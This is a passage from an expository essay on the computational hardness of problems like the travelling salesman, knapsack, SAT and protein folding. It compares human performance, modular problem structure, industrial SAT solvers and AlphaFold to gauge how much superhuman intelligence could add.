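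A much larger experiment found similar accuracy. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026) reports that 1,107 people produced more than 20 million tours, which were about 10% longer than the shortest possible. Each person completed about 18,000 tours on average, so lack of practice probably doesn't explain the gap.

### Competing accounts of the method

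If two links in a tour cross, reconnecting their ends removes the crossing and makes the tour shorter. The shortest tour on a flat map therefore never crosses itself, and it visits the cities on the outer boundary in order. People's tours nearly always have both properties. In the 1996 experiments, 449 of 455 tours visited the boundary cities in order, and only 11 had crossing lines.

MacGregor and colleagues concluded that people use the boundary as a guide. Their model works as follows:

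1. Imagine a rubber band around the outermost cities, then pick a starting city and a direction.
2. On the current stretch of the band, find the interior city that would add the least distance as a detour.
3. If that city fits better into another stretch, leave it for later and move on. Otherwise, add it to the tour here.
4. Repeat until the tour includes every city.

On a map of 48 cities, the model's tours averaged 602 in length, and those of 103 people averaged 606. The people's tours varied more, with the longest at 697, compared with 644 for the model.

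Vickers, Lee and colleagues (2003), in *The roles of the convex hull and the number of potential intersections*, proposed that people instead build up from local detail, seeing links between neighbouring cities that form small groups and then joining the groups in the same way. Dry and colleagues favour this account because the number of groups grows in proportion to the number of cities, which would explain the straight line. MacGregor objected that it was unclear how this differed from the nearest-neighbour rule, which produces tours that are longer than people's and often cross themselves.

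A third possibility is that people first plan a route between clusters of cities and then fill in the details. *Use of clustering in human solutions of the traveling salesperson problem* (Marupudi, Harsch and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 67 students. The students first circled the clusters they saw in 40 patterns of 10 to 30 dots, and later drew tours through the same dots. In 52% of cases, students finished each cluster they had circled before going on to the next.

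The students' tours are weaker evidence for clustering than they seem, because the shortest possible tours followed the students' clusters about as closely. Anyone who found a short tour by another method would often have matched the clusters too. The evidence for the boundary account has the same weakness. Timing is better evidence for clusters, because students took at least 50 milliseconds longer to move between clusters than within them, after allowing for the distance.

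All three accounts explain how people can draw a good tour without comparing whole tours, and they suggest that the skill depends heavily on vision. In *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"*, Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006) asked people to find the longest tour. Participants did significantly worse at this than at finding the shortest, and worse than a simple rule that always goes to the furthest unvisited city. Skill at drawing short tours is therefore a poor guide to how well people handle hard problems in general.

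### Packing a knapsack

The *knapsack problem* is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, given each item's weight and value. It is NP-hard, and a picture of the items helps much less than a map does.

A natural approach is the *greedy* method, which takes the items with the most value per kilogram first. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and there are three items:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
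|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | $9 | $1.50 |
| B | 5 kg | $7 | $1.40 |
| C | 5 kg | $6 | $1.20 |

The greedy method takes A, has no room for anything else, and ends with $9. The best choice is B and C, worth $13. A solver can find it by fixing each item in turn as the first choice and filling the rest greedily, since starting with B leads to C. The *Sahni-k* measure of difficulty is the smallest number of items a solver must fix for the greedy method to complete the best set, so this puzzle has a Sahni-k of 1.

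Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people two attempts at each of eight knapsack puzzles, with four minutes per attempt. The screen added up the weights and values for them. *Not so smart?*, a later study that used the same puzzles, reports that each had 10 or 12 items, and so at most 4,096 possible sets. People found the best set in 37.4% of attempts, and individual results ranged from one to nine successes in 16 attempts.

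The same people found sets worth 97.4% of the best possible value on average, compared with 85.3% for knapsacks filled at random. They came closest to the best value in the puzzles that the fewest people solved. Many people who found the best set apparently didn't realise it, since 31% of those who solved a puzzle on the first attempt failed on the second.

Success fell as the number of items and the Sahni-k measure rose. Murawski and Bossaerts also found that people tended to start with the items with the most value per unit of weight. They then swapped items in and out, but rarely reconsidered their earliest choices. This suggests that people start greedily and then search for improvements in a limited way. But with only eight puzzles, the experiment can't separate the possible causes of difficulty very well.

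### What makes a puzzle hard for people

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, looked for measures of difficulty that would apply to any puzzle. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a tour shorter than a given limit exists, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. For 3-SAT, participants flipped switches to try to light a row of bulbs, one for each clause. The knapsack results came from an earlier experiment by the same group.

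| Puzzle | Size | Candidate answers | Time limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 20 cities | More than 10^16 | 40 seconds | 85% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 64 | 25 seconds | 83% |
| 3-SAT | 5 variables | 32 | 110 seconds | 87% |

The researchers chose the sizes of the travelling salesman and 3-SAT puzzles to give an accuracy of about 85%, so similar scores were expected. The sizes are more informative than the scores, because people could cope with more than 10^16 candidates on a map but only a few dozen in the other two puzzles. The size of the search space is therefore a very poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a person.

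Puzzles of the same size also differed greatly in difficulty. The hardest travelling salesman puzzles had a limit on tour length close to the length of the shortest tour. If the limit is generous, many tours satisfy it, and if it is very strict, obviously none can. People spent longer on the hardest puzzles and still made more mistakes. How close the limit was to the best achievable value explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between travelling salesman puzzles and 47% between knapsack puzzles, but only 17% for 3-SAT.

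This pattern held even for puzzles whose correct answer was "no". Someone who tried candidates one by one would have to try them all to show that none worked, however close the limit was. Franco and colleagues concluded that people rule out many candidates without trying them, for example by noticing a few clauses that can't all be true at once.

### The tractable cognition thesis

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij has argued for a general limit of this kind, known as the *tractable cognition thesis*. Minds have limited time and memory, so they can perform only *tractable* computations, meaning that the time and memory they need stay manageable as the input grows. A theory in which people solve an intractable problem exactly on every input must therefore be wrong. Franco and colleagues note that, according to this line of research, many common models of planning, learning and reasoning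 by analogy require infeasible computations.

In van Rooij's version, a computation can still be tractable if its cost grows exponentially, as long as that growth is only in a quantity that stays small. For example, in the travelling salesman problem on a flat map, the shortest tour visits the boundary cities in order. An exact method therefore only needs to track how far round the boundary it has gone and which interior cities it has visited. With n cities in total, k of them interior, the work grows roughly as 2^k times a small power of n, so a map with 1,000 cities on the boundary and five inside is easy to solve.

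The 1996 experiments fit this idea, because difficulty depended on the number of interior cities rather than the total. But the idea can't explain how people handle large maps. The 120-city maps that Dry and colleagues used had only 12 or 13 cities on the boundary and more than 100 inside. People finished these maps in minutes because they needed to find only a fairly short tour, not the shortest one.

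The thesis relies on worst-case results, but people mostly face small or easy inputs, which even an exponential method can solve quickly. It also assumes that a theory of computers applies to brains. *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, a review of the experiments, calls this an open empirical question, since nobody has a formal description of how the brain computes. Franco and colleagues add that dividing tasks into feasible and infeasible can't explain why people find some feasible tasks harder than others.

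If the thesis is even roughly right, people have only ever found approximate solutions to large hard problems, so a solver that approximates better can beat them without the exponential search an exact solution would require.

### How the measure changes the size of the lead

On a map of 120 cities, the shortest possible tour is about 10% shorter than the average person's, so no amount of intelligence can beat the average person by more than that. The lead is much larger when measured by the number of cities handled, because the world tour has almost 16,000 times as many.

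Nobody has asked people to draw a tour of the 81,998 Korean bars, so the second comparison is a little unfair to them. At 1.7 seconds per city, a person could draw one in about 39 hours. If that tour were still 11% longer than the shortest, which is a guess well beyond the range of the experiments, it would add about 20 days to a walk of 178 days. Helsgaun's first tour added less than four hours. The machine's tour would therefore take about 10% less time to walk than the person's, but its excess over the shortest tour would be less than a hundredth as large.

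The same thing happens with knapsacks. A computer that checks a million sets per second can check all 4,096 in about four milliseconds and always find the best one. That raises the success rate from 37% to 100%, but it increases the average value by less than 3%.

Even by brute force, a computer can solve much larger 3-SAT puzzles than people can. A computer that checks a billion settings per second could exhaust a 36-variable puzzle in the 110 seconds that people had for five variables. A given increase in speed adds only a fixed number of variables, but people start from so few that the total increases sevenfold. People could certainly manage more than five variables with pencil, paper and more time, so the true ratio is probably smaller.

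### One person, a group or an organisation

An unaided volunteer working for a few minutes is a low baseline. Groups do better, even without any special skill. At least one of the 20 participants quickly found the best set in each of Murawski and Bossaerts's eight puzzles, so the group would have solved them all by pooling their answers and keeping the most valuable set. Tours are harder to pool, but *Wisdom of the Crowds in Traveling Salesman Problems* describes a way to combine a group's tours into one. On average, the combined tours were better than those of the best individual.

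Expertise matters more. Dantzig's team proved by hand in 1954 that a tour was the shortest, which volunteers can't do. In chess, programs lead the best human player by 665 rating points, and they lead an average player by even more.

People can also use computers. MacGregor and colleagues cite experiments from 1971 in which people working with a computer found tours at least as short as those the computer found alone, and often shorter. Today, an organisation that needs a route can run a solver such as LKH or Concorde.

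An organisation with its software is the right baseline for estimating how much a superhuman AI would add to what society can already do. Against that baseline, the AI could barely shorten ordinary tours. But this doesn't show that intelligence brings little benefit, because people had to invent the methods that brought tours so close to the shortest possible length. Where no such software exists yet, the baseline is a team of experts with general-purpose tools, and their answers may be as far from the best one as route planners' answers were before 1954.

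## Combination safes and industrial formulas: problems with modular structure

A team of experts usually divides a large problem into parts. If the parts are independent and each is small, the total work grows only in proportion to their number. In that case, the premise that agents can solve hard tasks only at small sizes fails. How often it fails depends on how many large problems can be divided this way, and on what happens when the parts affect one another slightly.

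### A safe that clicks

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries the 100^10 = 10^20 combinations blindly can expect to go through about half of them, which takes about 1.6 trillion years at one try per second. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, with about 50 tries each, and open the safe after about 500 tries, or just over eight minutes.

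Suppose each dial on a safe has 100 positions. If the dials give no feedback, a thief has to search through whole combinations, and a machine that tries them a million times faster lets him open a safe with only three more dials in the same time. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, he can solve the dials one at a time, and the same machine lets him open a safe with a million times as many dials.

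The same arithmetic applies to any problem that splits up. Suppose that a problem of size n costs c^n to search, and that it consists of k independent parts of equal size. Each part has size n/k and costs c^(n/k), so the whole problem costs

k·c^(n/k)

instead of c^n. The table applies this to a box with 40 on-off switches, at one try per second.

| Independent groups | Switches in each | Tries to cover every setting | Time |
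|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | nearly 35,000 years |
| 2 | 20 | 2.1 million | 24 days |
| 4 | 10 | 4,096 | 68 minutes |
| 8 | 5 | 256 | 4 minutes |
| 40 | 1 | 80 | 80 seconds |

If the parts keep a fixed size s as the problem grows, there are n/s of them and the total search effort is (n/s)·c^s. This is proportional to n, so doubling the effort doubles the size of problem that can be solved instead of adding a fixed amount to it.

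Splitting a problem into parts helps much only if the solver can tell that one part is right before the others are, as the click allows. Every part also has to be small, because the largest one takes up most of the search. Splitting 40 switches into a group of 39 and a group of one saves only half the work.

### Two watchmakers

Simon also told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

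Suppose the phone rings during one in every hundred placements of a part. If p is the chance of an interruption, finishing an assembly of r parts takes on average

((1 − p)^(−r) − 1) / p

placements, counting the wasted ones. Tempus has r = 1,000 and needs about 2.3 million placements per watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies, each with r = 10. They take 10.6 placements each, or about 1,170 in total. At a minute per placement, Hora finishes a watch in under 20 hours, and Tempus needs 4.4 years without a break.

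That makes Hora about 2,000 times faster. Simon estimated about 4,000 because, in a rough calculation, he assumed Hora places only five parts per attempt, although nine attempts in ten reach all ten.

Tempus's assembly time grows exponentially with the number of parts. The base is only 1/0.99, or about 1.01, but over 1,000 parts even that makes assembly impractically slow. The advantage of building in units depends heavily on the base. If the phone rang a tenth as often, Tempus would take only about 1.5 times as long as Hora.

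### Near-decomposable systems

Unlike the clicking safe, most real systems don't split perfectly into independent parts. Simon called these systems *near-decomposable*, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, well-insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature at first varies from cubicle to cubicle, it evens out within each room in a few hours but takes days to even out across the building. An engineer can therefore study each room over a few hours almost as if the others did not exist. Over several days the rooms do affect one another, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough.

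Simon expected most complex things in nature to have this structure, for the same reason that Hora's business survives. A complex form can arise by chance much faster if there are stable intermediate forms. Among possible complex forms, he wrote, hierarchies "are the ones that have the time to evolve". He thought human problem solving worked similarly, with partial results that show recognisable progress serving as the stable units. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) reviews examples of modular structure in proteins, metabolic networks, gene networks and food webs.

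Simon admitted that his model of evolution was too simple for its numbers to be taken seriously. He also noted that near-decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems, so their frequency in nature needs an explanation. He saw an alternative to his own explanation, which is that people may find hierarchies everywhere because they can't understand systems of any other kind. If so, the problems people have solved are a biased sample, and the unsolved ones may have parts that are much more interdependent.

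Another objection, from philosophers of biology, draws on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's models of gene networks, in which complex systems pass through stable intermediate stages without being made of separable parts. If those models are as plausible as Simon's, evolution doesn't have to produce modular systems, even if it often does.

### When the parts interact a little

Weak interactions make a search longer, but often not by much. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to count the six-day plans in which the shop is never closed two days in a row or open three days in a row. Brute force checks all 2^6 = 64 plans. A better method goes through the days in order and keeps only the number of valid plans so far, grouped by whether the shop was open or closed on each of the last two days.

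| Last two days | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, open | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Open, closed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Closed, open | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The method computes each column from the one before. A plan can end with "open, closed" if the previous column's plan ended with "open, open" or "closed, open", so the method adds those two counts. A plan can end with "open, open" only if the day before those two was closed, so the method copies the previous count for "closed, open". There are nine valid plans for the six days.

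The method takes at most eight steps per day, because there are four possible patterns for the previous two days and two choices for the next. A full year takes fewer than 3,000 steps, while brute force would have to check about 10^110 plans. A rule about seven days in a row would require tracking the previous six days, which takes up to 128 steps per day, and a rule about 60 days in a row would require too many steps for the method to be useful.

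*Treewidth* measures this for any pattern of conditions. Its definition uses a graph with a point for each variable and a line joining any two variables that appear in the same condition. The points are put into overlapping groups, and the groups are arranged in a tree, so that joined points always share a group and the groups containing any one point form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth, w, is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement where that size is smallest. For the shop, the groups are days 1–3, days 2–4 and so on, so w = 2. With n yes-or-no variables, the total work is roughly n·2^(w+1), which is exponential in w but only linear in n.

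A row of variables in which each affects only the next has a treewidth of 1, however long it is. A square grid of 10,000 variables has a treewidth of 100, which reduces the exponent from 10,000 to about 100 but still leaves far too much to search. If each of n variables shares a condition with every other, the treewidth is n − 1, and this method does not reduce the search.

Even a condition on all the variables can add little to the search if it involves only a total. If the shop may open on at most 250 days a year, the method has to track the number of open days so far as well as the last two days, which takes under a million steps for the year. Simon's rooms also interact through an average, not through the details of each cubicle.

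### Formulas from chips and software

Industry provides the most thorough test of these ideas. To check that a redesigned chip behaves like the old one, an engineer can turn both circuits into a single formula. Each wire becomes a yes-or-no variable, each logic gate becomes a few clauses about the wires attached to it, and one more condition requires the outputs of the two circuits to differ. A solution gives an input on which the new design's output differs from the old one's, and if no solution exists, the designs are equivalent. Programmers check software in much the same way.

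*Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*, by Williams, Gomes and Selman, reports that by 2003 solvers could handle formulas from planning and design checking with up to a million variables and five million clauses. The best worst-case guarantee for 3-SAT is that 2^60 steps are enough for only about 155 variables. Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new subexponential algorithms will ever beat the method that industrial solvers already use.

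That method is *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL. It dates from the mid-1990s and extends an older procedure, DPLL, which guesses values one at a time and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Suppose a program has to decide which software packages to install, and the conditions include these three:

1. If A is installed, B must be too.
2. If B and C are installed, D must be too.
3. B, C and D cannot all be installed together.

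A CDCL solver might proceed as follows:

1. It guesses that A is installed. Condition 1 then leaves only one possibility for B, so the solver installs B without guessing. This step is *unit propagation*.
2. It guesses that E, an unrelated package, is installed. Nothing follows from this.
3. It guesses that C is installed. Condition 2 forces D, which breaks condition 3.
4. It traces the contradiction back to its causes. Only B and C were involved, so the solver combines conditions 2 and 3 into a new one, that B and C cannot both be installed, and adds it to the list.
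5. It jumps back past the guess about E to the point where it installed B. The new condition now rules out C, and the search continues from there.

DPLL would have undone only the guess about C. With 30 unrelated packages in place of E, it could run into the same contradiction for each combination of them, up to a billion times, while the CDCL solver runs into it once. The CDCL solver stops when every variable has a value that satisfies the conditions, or when the learned clauses contradict one another outright, which proves there is no solution.

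Modern solvers also choose which variable to guess next using rules that adapt during the search, often restart while keeping what they have learned, and delete learned clauses that seem useless.

### Backdoors

CDCL still takes exponential time on some formulas, so its speed on industrial ones must come partly from the formulas themselves. Williams, Gomes and Selman proposed that many industrial formulas have a small *backdoor*, a set of variables that, given the right values, leaves a formula simple enough for a fast procedure such as unit propagation to find a solution.

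"Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity" estimated backdoor sizes by recording how few variables a solver had to set before the rest of the formula became easy to solve. A logistics planning formula with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of only 12. Across five formulas with 1,235 to 8,704 variables, the backdoors contained 12 to 53 variables.

Twelve variables have only 4,096 possible settings, but a solver first has to find the right twelve, and there are more than 10^37 ways to choose 12 variables from 6,783. Williams and colleagues proved that a solver with a good enough rule for choosing variables can avoid most of this search. With such a rule, repeated restarts solve the formula in polynomial time if the backdoor contains no more than about log n variables.

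The measurements cover only formulas that have solutions. For these, it is enough that one setting of the backdoor variables makes the rest of the formula easy to solve. Showing that a chip design is correct means proving that no solution exists, which calls for a *strong backdoor*, a set of variables for which every setting makes the rest easy. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) add in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that backdoor sizes are so hard to compute that nobody knows whether the published examples are typical of large industrial formulas.

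It is also unclear why small backdoors exist. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) suggests that they may come from the structured way in which people design complex systems. They could even be a sign of inefficient design. If small backdoors do come from human design, industrial formulas would be easy for a reason that doesn't apply to problems nobody designed.

### Communities of variables

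A more direct way to look for modular structure is to draw the network of variables and see whether it forms clusters. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues, 2016) did this for formulas from a 2013 solver competition. It measured their *modularity*, which is the share of connections that fall inside clusters minus the share expected if the connections were random but each variable kept the same number of them. In other kinds of network, values above 0.7 are rare.

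Most families of industrial formulas scored around 0.8, while random 3-SAT formulas of the hardest kind scored between 0.15 and 0.19. The random formulas score above zero because the algorithm looks for the best clusters it can find in each formula, and some always occur by chance. In nearly every industrial family, more than 99% of the variables belonged to a single connected network, so the formulas are near-decomposable and the simple rule for independent parts does not apply.

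Ansótegui and colleagues also tested whether a CDCL solver works within the clusters. They ran a solver until it had reached 100,000 contradictions, added the learned clauses it had kept to the formula, and measured modularity again using the original clusters.

| Formulas from | Modularity at the start | With learned clauses, same clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware checks (IBM) | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Planning | 0.85 | 0.42 |
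| Software checks | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| The DES cipher | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| The VMPC cipher | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The large drop from the first column of scores to the second means that many learned clauses link variables from different clusters. If the solver dealt with one cluster at a time, most learned clauses would stay inside clusters and the second column would be about as high as the first. The solver may still benefit from the clusters, but unlike the thief with the dials, it doesn't simply solve them separately.

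The DES row is a reason for caution in using modularity to measure exploitable structure. Cipher designers try to remove any structure that would help a search, yet the DES formulas score higher than those from planning. A cipher's circuit has local wiring like any other circuit, and this raises the modularity score whether or not a solver can exploit it.

There is some evidence that clusters matter for solving speed. *Impact of Community Structure on SAT Solver Performance* (Newsham, Ganesh et al., 2014) reported a correlation between community structure and the running time of CDCL solvers. Newsham's thesis, *An Analysis of the Effect of Community Structure on SAT Solver Performance* (2015), concluded that community structure predicts solving time better than the number of clauses per variable does, but does not fully explain it.

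### Doubts about the explanation

Mull, Fremont and Seshia showed that high modularity does not guarantee that a formula is easy to solve. Combining ten copies of any hard formula, with new variable names in each, produces a formula with a modularity of at least 0.9, because the copies have no variables in common. Solving the combined formula still means solving the original.

Such a formula might not matter in practice, because somebody has to construct it on purpose. Mull and colleagues also studied random formulas designed to resemble industrial ones, with most clauses inside clusters and a few between them. CDCL derives every clause it learns from earlier ones by *resolution*, the rule the solver used to combine conditions 2 and 3 in the packages example. If a formula has no solution, CDCL therefore needs at least as many steps as the shortest resolution proof of that fact. For these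 random formulas, that proof is almost always exponentially long, even when modularity is high.

The theorem applies only to formulas with fewer than about n^(1/10) clusters, where n is the number of variables. Ignoring constants, that is about four clusters for a million variables, whereas the industrial families typically had between 10 and 80. Mull and colleagues found in experiments that formulas stay hard with many more clusters than the theorem covers. They concluded that easy industrial formulas probably have some additional structure.

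Treewidth doesn't seem to be the missing structure either. A formula with a small treewidth is easy for a solver that builds tables like the shopkeeper's, but CDCL doesn't work that way, and Mull and colleagues cite evidence that treewidth predicts its running time poorly. Looking for clusters within clusters, as in Simon's hierarchies, is more promising. Measures of this nested structure are strongly related to solving time and separate easy industrial formulas from hard artificial ones very accurately. They also avoid the known counterexamples to ordinary modularity.

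Industrial formulas have structure, and CDCL does well on them, but researchers only partly understand how the two are linked. For the argument about intelligence, CDCL's speed on these formulas matters more than the explanation. But without an explanation, it is hard to predict which other large problems will be easy.

### Old solvers on new computers

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* found that software had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress in SAT solving. It compared old and new teams of solvers, both using CDCL, on a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 Xeon. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the average number solved.

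| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001), siege (2003) | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019), MapleSat19 (2019) | 94 | 191 |

Compared with running old solvers on the old computer, new hardware alone increases the number of formulas solved by 27, and new software alone increases it by 41. Together they increase it by 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The newer solvers benefited much more from the extra speed and memory than the older ones did. Grasp solved 73 formulas on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while MapleSat19 went from 77 to 195. The true combined gain may be even larger, because the modern solvers on the modern computer solved almost all of the available formulas.

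It is less certain that better software helped more than better hardware. If a formula counts as solved when at least one of a team's three solvers finished it, the old solvers on the new computer and the new solvers on the old computer tie at 124 each. The test formulas came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often tuned their solvers on this collection, which probably favours the newer ones.

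The experiment also included programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who implemented several methods in a uniform style without special programming tricks. On the 2019 computer, his basic DPLL solver finished 4 of the 200 formulas and his CDCL solver finished 98. On the 1999 computer, the CDCL solver finished 31, far more than the older DPLL method finished on a machine 20 years newer.

The researchers did not plan to repeat the contest soon, because developers would start tuning their solvers for old hardware, which would distort the comparison. The basic method has changed little since then. In a November 2026 prediction, Fortnow still treated CDCL as the standard that any new algorithm would have to beat.

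### Problems that don't come apart

The same solvers do badly on random formulas, even much smaller ones. A random 3-SAT formula almost always has a solution if it has fewer than about 4.25 clauses per variable, and almost never does if it has more. The hardest formulas lie close to this threshold. Near the threshold, each variable appears in about 13 clauses, with about 25 other variables picked at random from the whole formula, so there are no clusters for a solver to use. Almost all such formulas without solutions need exponentially long proofs by resolution, so no refinement of CDCL's guessing or learning rules can make it fast on them.

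Another of Kauffman's models, the NK model, covers the cases in between. Each of N switches contributes to a total score, and its contribution depends on its own position and the positions of K others. If K is 0, a solver can find the best setting of 40 switches in 41 tries by flipping each switch once and keeping the changes that help.

If K is 39, every switch affects every contribution. Flipping one switch changes the score to an unrelated random value, so knowing a good setting doesn't help in finding a better one. Each setting has 40 neighbours that differ from it by one switch, and the chance that it scores higher than all of them is 1 in 41. About 27 billion of the roughly 1.1 trillion settings are therefore peaks that no single flip can improve. A solver that improves the score one flip at a time stops at the first peak it reaches. The only way to be certain of finding the highest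 peak is to try every setting, which is the kind of problem cipher designers aim for.

When K is 2, each switch depends on two others, and the time the shopkeeper's method takes to find the best setting depends on which two. If they are the switch's neighbours in a row, the time is proportional to the number of switches. If they are chosen at random, the treewidth grows in proportion to the number of switches, and the time grows exponentially.

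## Protein folding: the argument's own example

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds, that folds into a compact shape. The chain doesn't split neatly into independent parts, because amino acids far apart on it often touch once it folds. Naam used protein folding as an example of a problem that stays hard despite huge growth in computing power. In 2020, six years after his first post, the program AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes in an international test about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them.

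A protein's shape determines much of what it does, such as which molecules it binds. Reading the sequence of amino acids is easy, but measuring the shape can take years, so biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, trace the problem to a 1961 experiment by Christian Anfinsen, which showed that the sequence encodes the shape. They also point out that predicting the final shape is different from explaining how the chain reaches it.

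### Levinthal's calculation

In the late 1960s Cyrus Levinthal calculated how long a protein would take to fold if it tried its possible shapes at random. *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* (Ivankov and Finkelstein, 2020) gives a conservative estimate for a chain of 100 amino acids, each with only two possible positions. If the chain changed shape every trillionth of a second, about as fast as its atoms vibrate, trying all 2^100 shapes would take about 40 billion years, three times the age of the universe. Experiments suggest about ten positions per amino acid, which raises the time to about 3 × 10^80 years. Yet most proteins that fold as a single unit do so in milliseconds to seconds.

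A computer that tried every shape would need a trillion times more computing power to handle 40 more amino acids if each could take two positions, or 12 more if each could take ten.

Levinthal did not believe that proteins search this way. According to *Protein Structure Prediction*, he proposed that neighbouring amino acids quickly form stable local structures, which greatly reduce the number of shapes left to try.

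### How real chains avoid the search

Even a weak preference for the right local shape greatly shortens the search. In the two-position example, suppose each amino acid is three times as likely to be in its correct position as in the wrong one. The probability that the whole chain is correct is then (3/4)^100, or about one in 3 trillion. At a trillion shapes per second, the chain finds the right one in about three seconds. The time still grows exponentially with the length of the chain, but the base has fallen from 2 to 4/3. An energy difference about equal to that of ordinary thermal motion is enough to produce this preference. Rose, in *Protein folding*, credits Zwanzig and colleagues with showing that a suitably biased search resolves the paradox.

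The usual picture is an *energy landscape*, a surface on which each point is a possible shape of the protein and the height is that shape's energy. Levinthal's random search is like looking for one hole on a vast, flat golf course. A natural protein's landscape is more like a rough funnel that slopes towards the folded shape from most directions.

Ivankov and Finkelstein accept that such funnels exist but argue that they don't fully explain fast folding. Proteins can also fold under conditions in which the folded and unfolded states are equally stable, so there is no overall slope towards the folded state. Their explanation is as follows:

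1. Part of the chain happens to reach its final shape and forms a core.
2. More amino acids join the core. Each loses freedom of movement, which makes joining less likely, but gains the attraction of its new neighbours, which makes it more likely. The two effects nearly cancel.
3. They don't quite cancel at the core's surface, where amino acids still lack some of their neighbours. The barrier to folding therefore grows with the area of the surface, not with the length of the chain.

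For a chain of L amino acids, this gives a folding time of roughly

10 nanoseconds × e^(k·L^(2/3))

where k is between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how tangled the final shape is. For 100 amino acids, the time ranges from half a millisecond to 12 days. Inside a cell, where the folded state is usually more stable, folding can be up to 100,000 times faster. The growth is subexponential but still steep. If k is 1, a chain of 100 amino acids that had twice as long to fold could be only about five amino acids longer.

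Longer proteins usually consist of several *domains*, sections that fold more or less separately. Like the watches made by Simon's watchmaker Hora, they don't have to be assembled all at once.

### What has been proved hard

The best-known hardness proofs concern a simplified model of proteins, the *HP model*. Each amino acid is either H, which avoids water, or P, which doesn't. The chain lies on a grid, with at most one amino acid at each point. A fold scores one for each pair of Hs that are next to each other on the grid but not along the chain, and the fold with the highest score has the lowest energy. Blopig's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* gives the chain HPPH as the simplest example. It scores 0 when laid out straight and 1 when bent into a square, because the bend puts its two ends next to each other.

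*On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues, 1998) proved that finding the best fold on a flat grid is NP-hard. *Protein folding in the hydrophobic-hydrophilic (HP) model is NP-complete* (Berger and Leighton, 1998) proved the same for a three-dimensional grid. The flat-grid proof starts from a problem known to be hard, finding a path that visits every point of a network once. It converts the network into a chain that can reach a certain score only if such a path exists, so anyone who could always find the best fold could also solve the path problem.

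Crescenzi and colleagues saw their result as a more compelling statement of Levinthal's paradox, because even a greatly simplified version of folding turned out to be hard. But the chains in their proof are far longer than proteins. The proof's formulas turn a network of just four points into a chain of more than 10^50 units, whereas a single protein domain has at most about 500 amino acids. Another proof might need much shorter chains, but this one doesn't show that any chain of realistic length is hard to fold.

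NP-hardness also describes the worst case over all possible sequences, and evolution has kept only a tiny fraction of them. A protein that gets stuck in the wrong shape usually doesn't work, so natural selection tends to remove it. Ivankov and Finkelstein note that domains too large or too tangled to fold in a reasonable time do not occur in nature. Bouatta and colleagues note that some natural proteins, such as those that help viruses fuse with cells, don't reach their lowest-energy shape.

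*The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* (2026) considers whether the success of machine learning on proteins might be a sign that P equals NP, but finds it more likely that real folding is not one of the hardest problems in NP. The second explanation is much better supported. Success at predicting natural proteins does not show that a program can fold every possible sequence, which is what the theorems are about.

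### Scores before and after AlphaFold 2

Every two years, the CASP contest gives research teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not published, or will soon measure. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes the main score, which runs from 0 to 100, as the average of four percentages, the shares of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. As a rough guide, a score of 70 means the overall layout is right, and a score above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as an experiment.

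Bouatta and colleagues report the scores for the hardest category, proteins with no detectable resemblance to any known structure. The best median score was about 40 in 2016. The first AlphaFold, from the AI company DeepMind, raised it to 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median over all categories was 92.4, and it scored below 70 on only five of about 100 targets.

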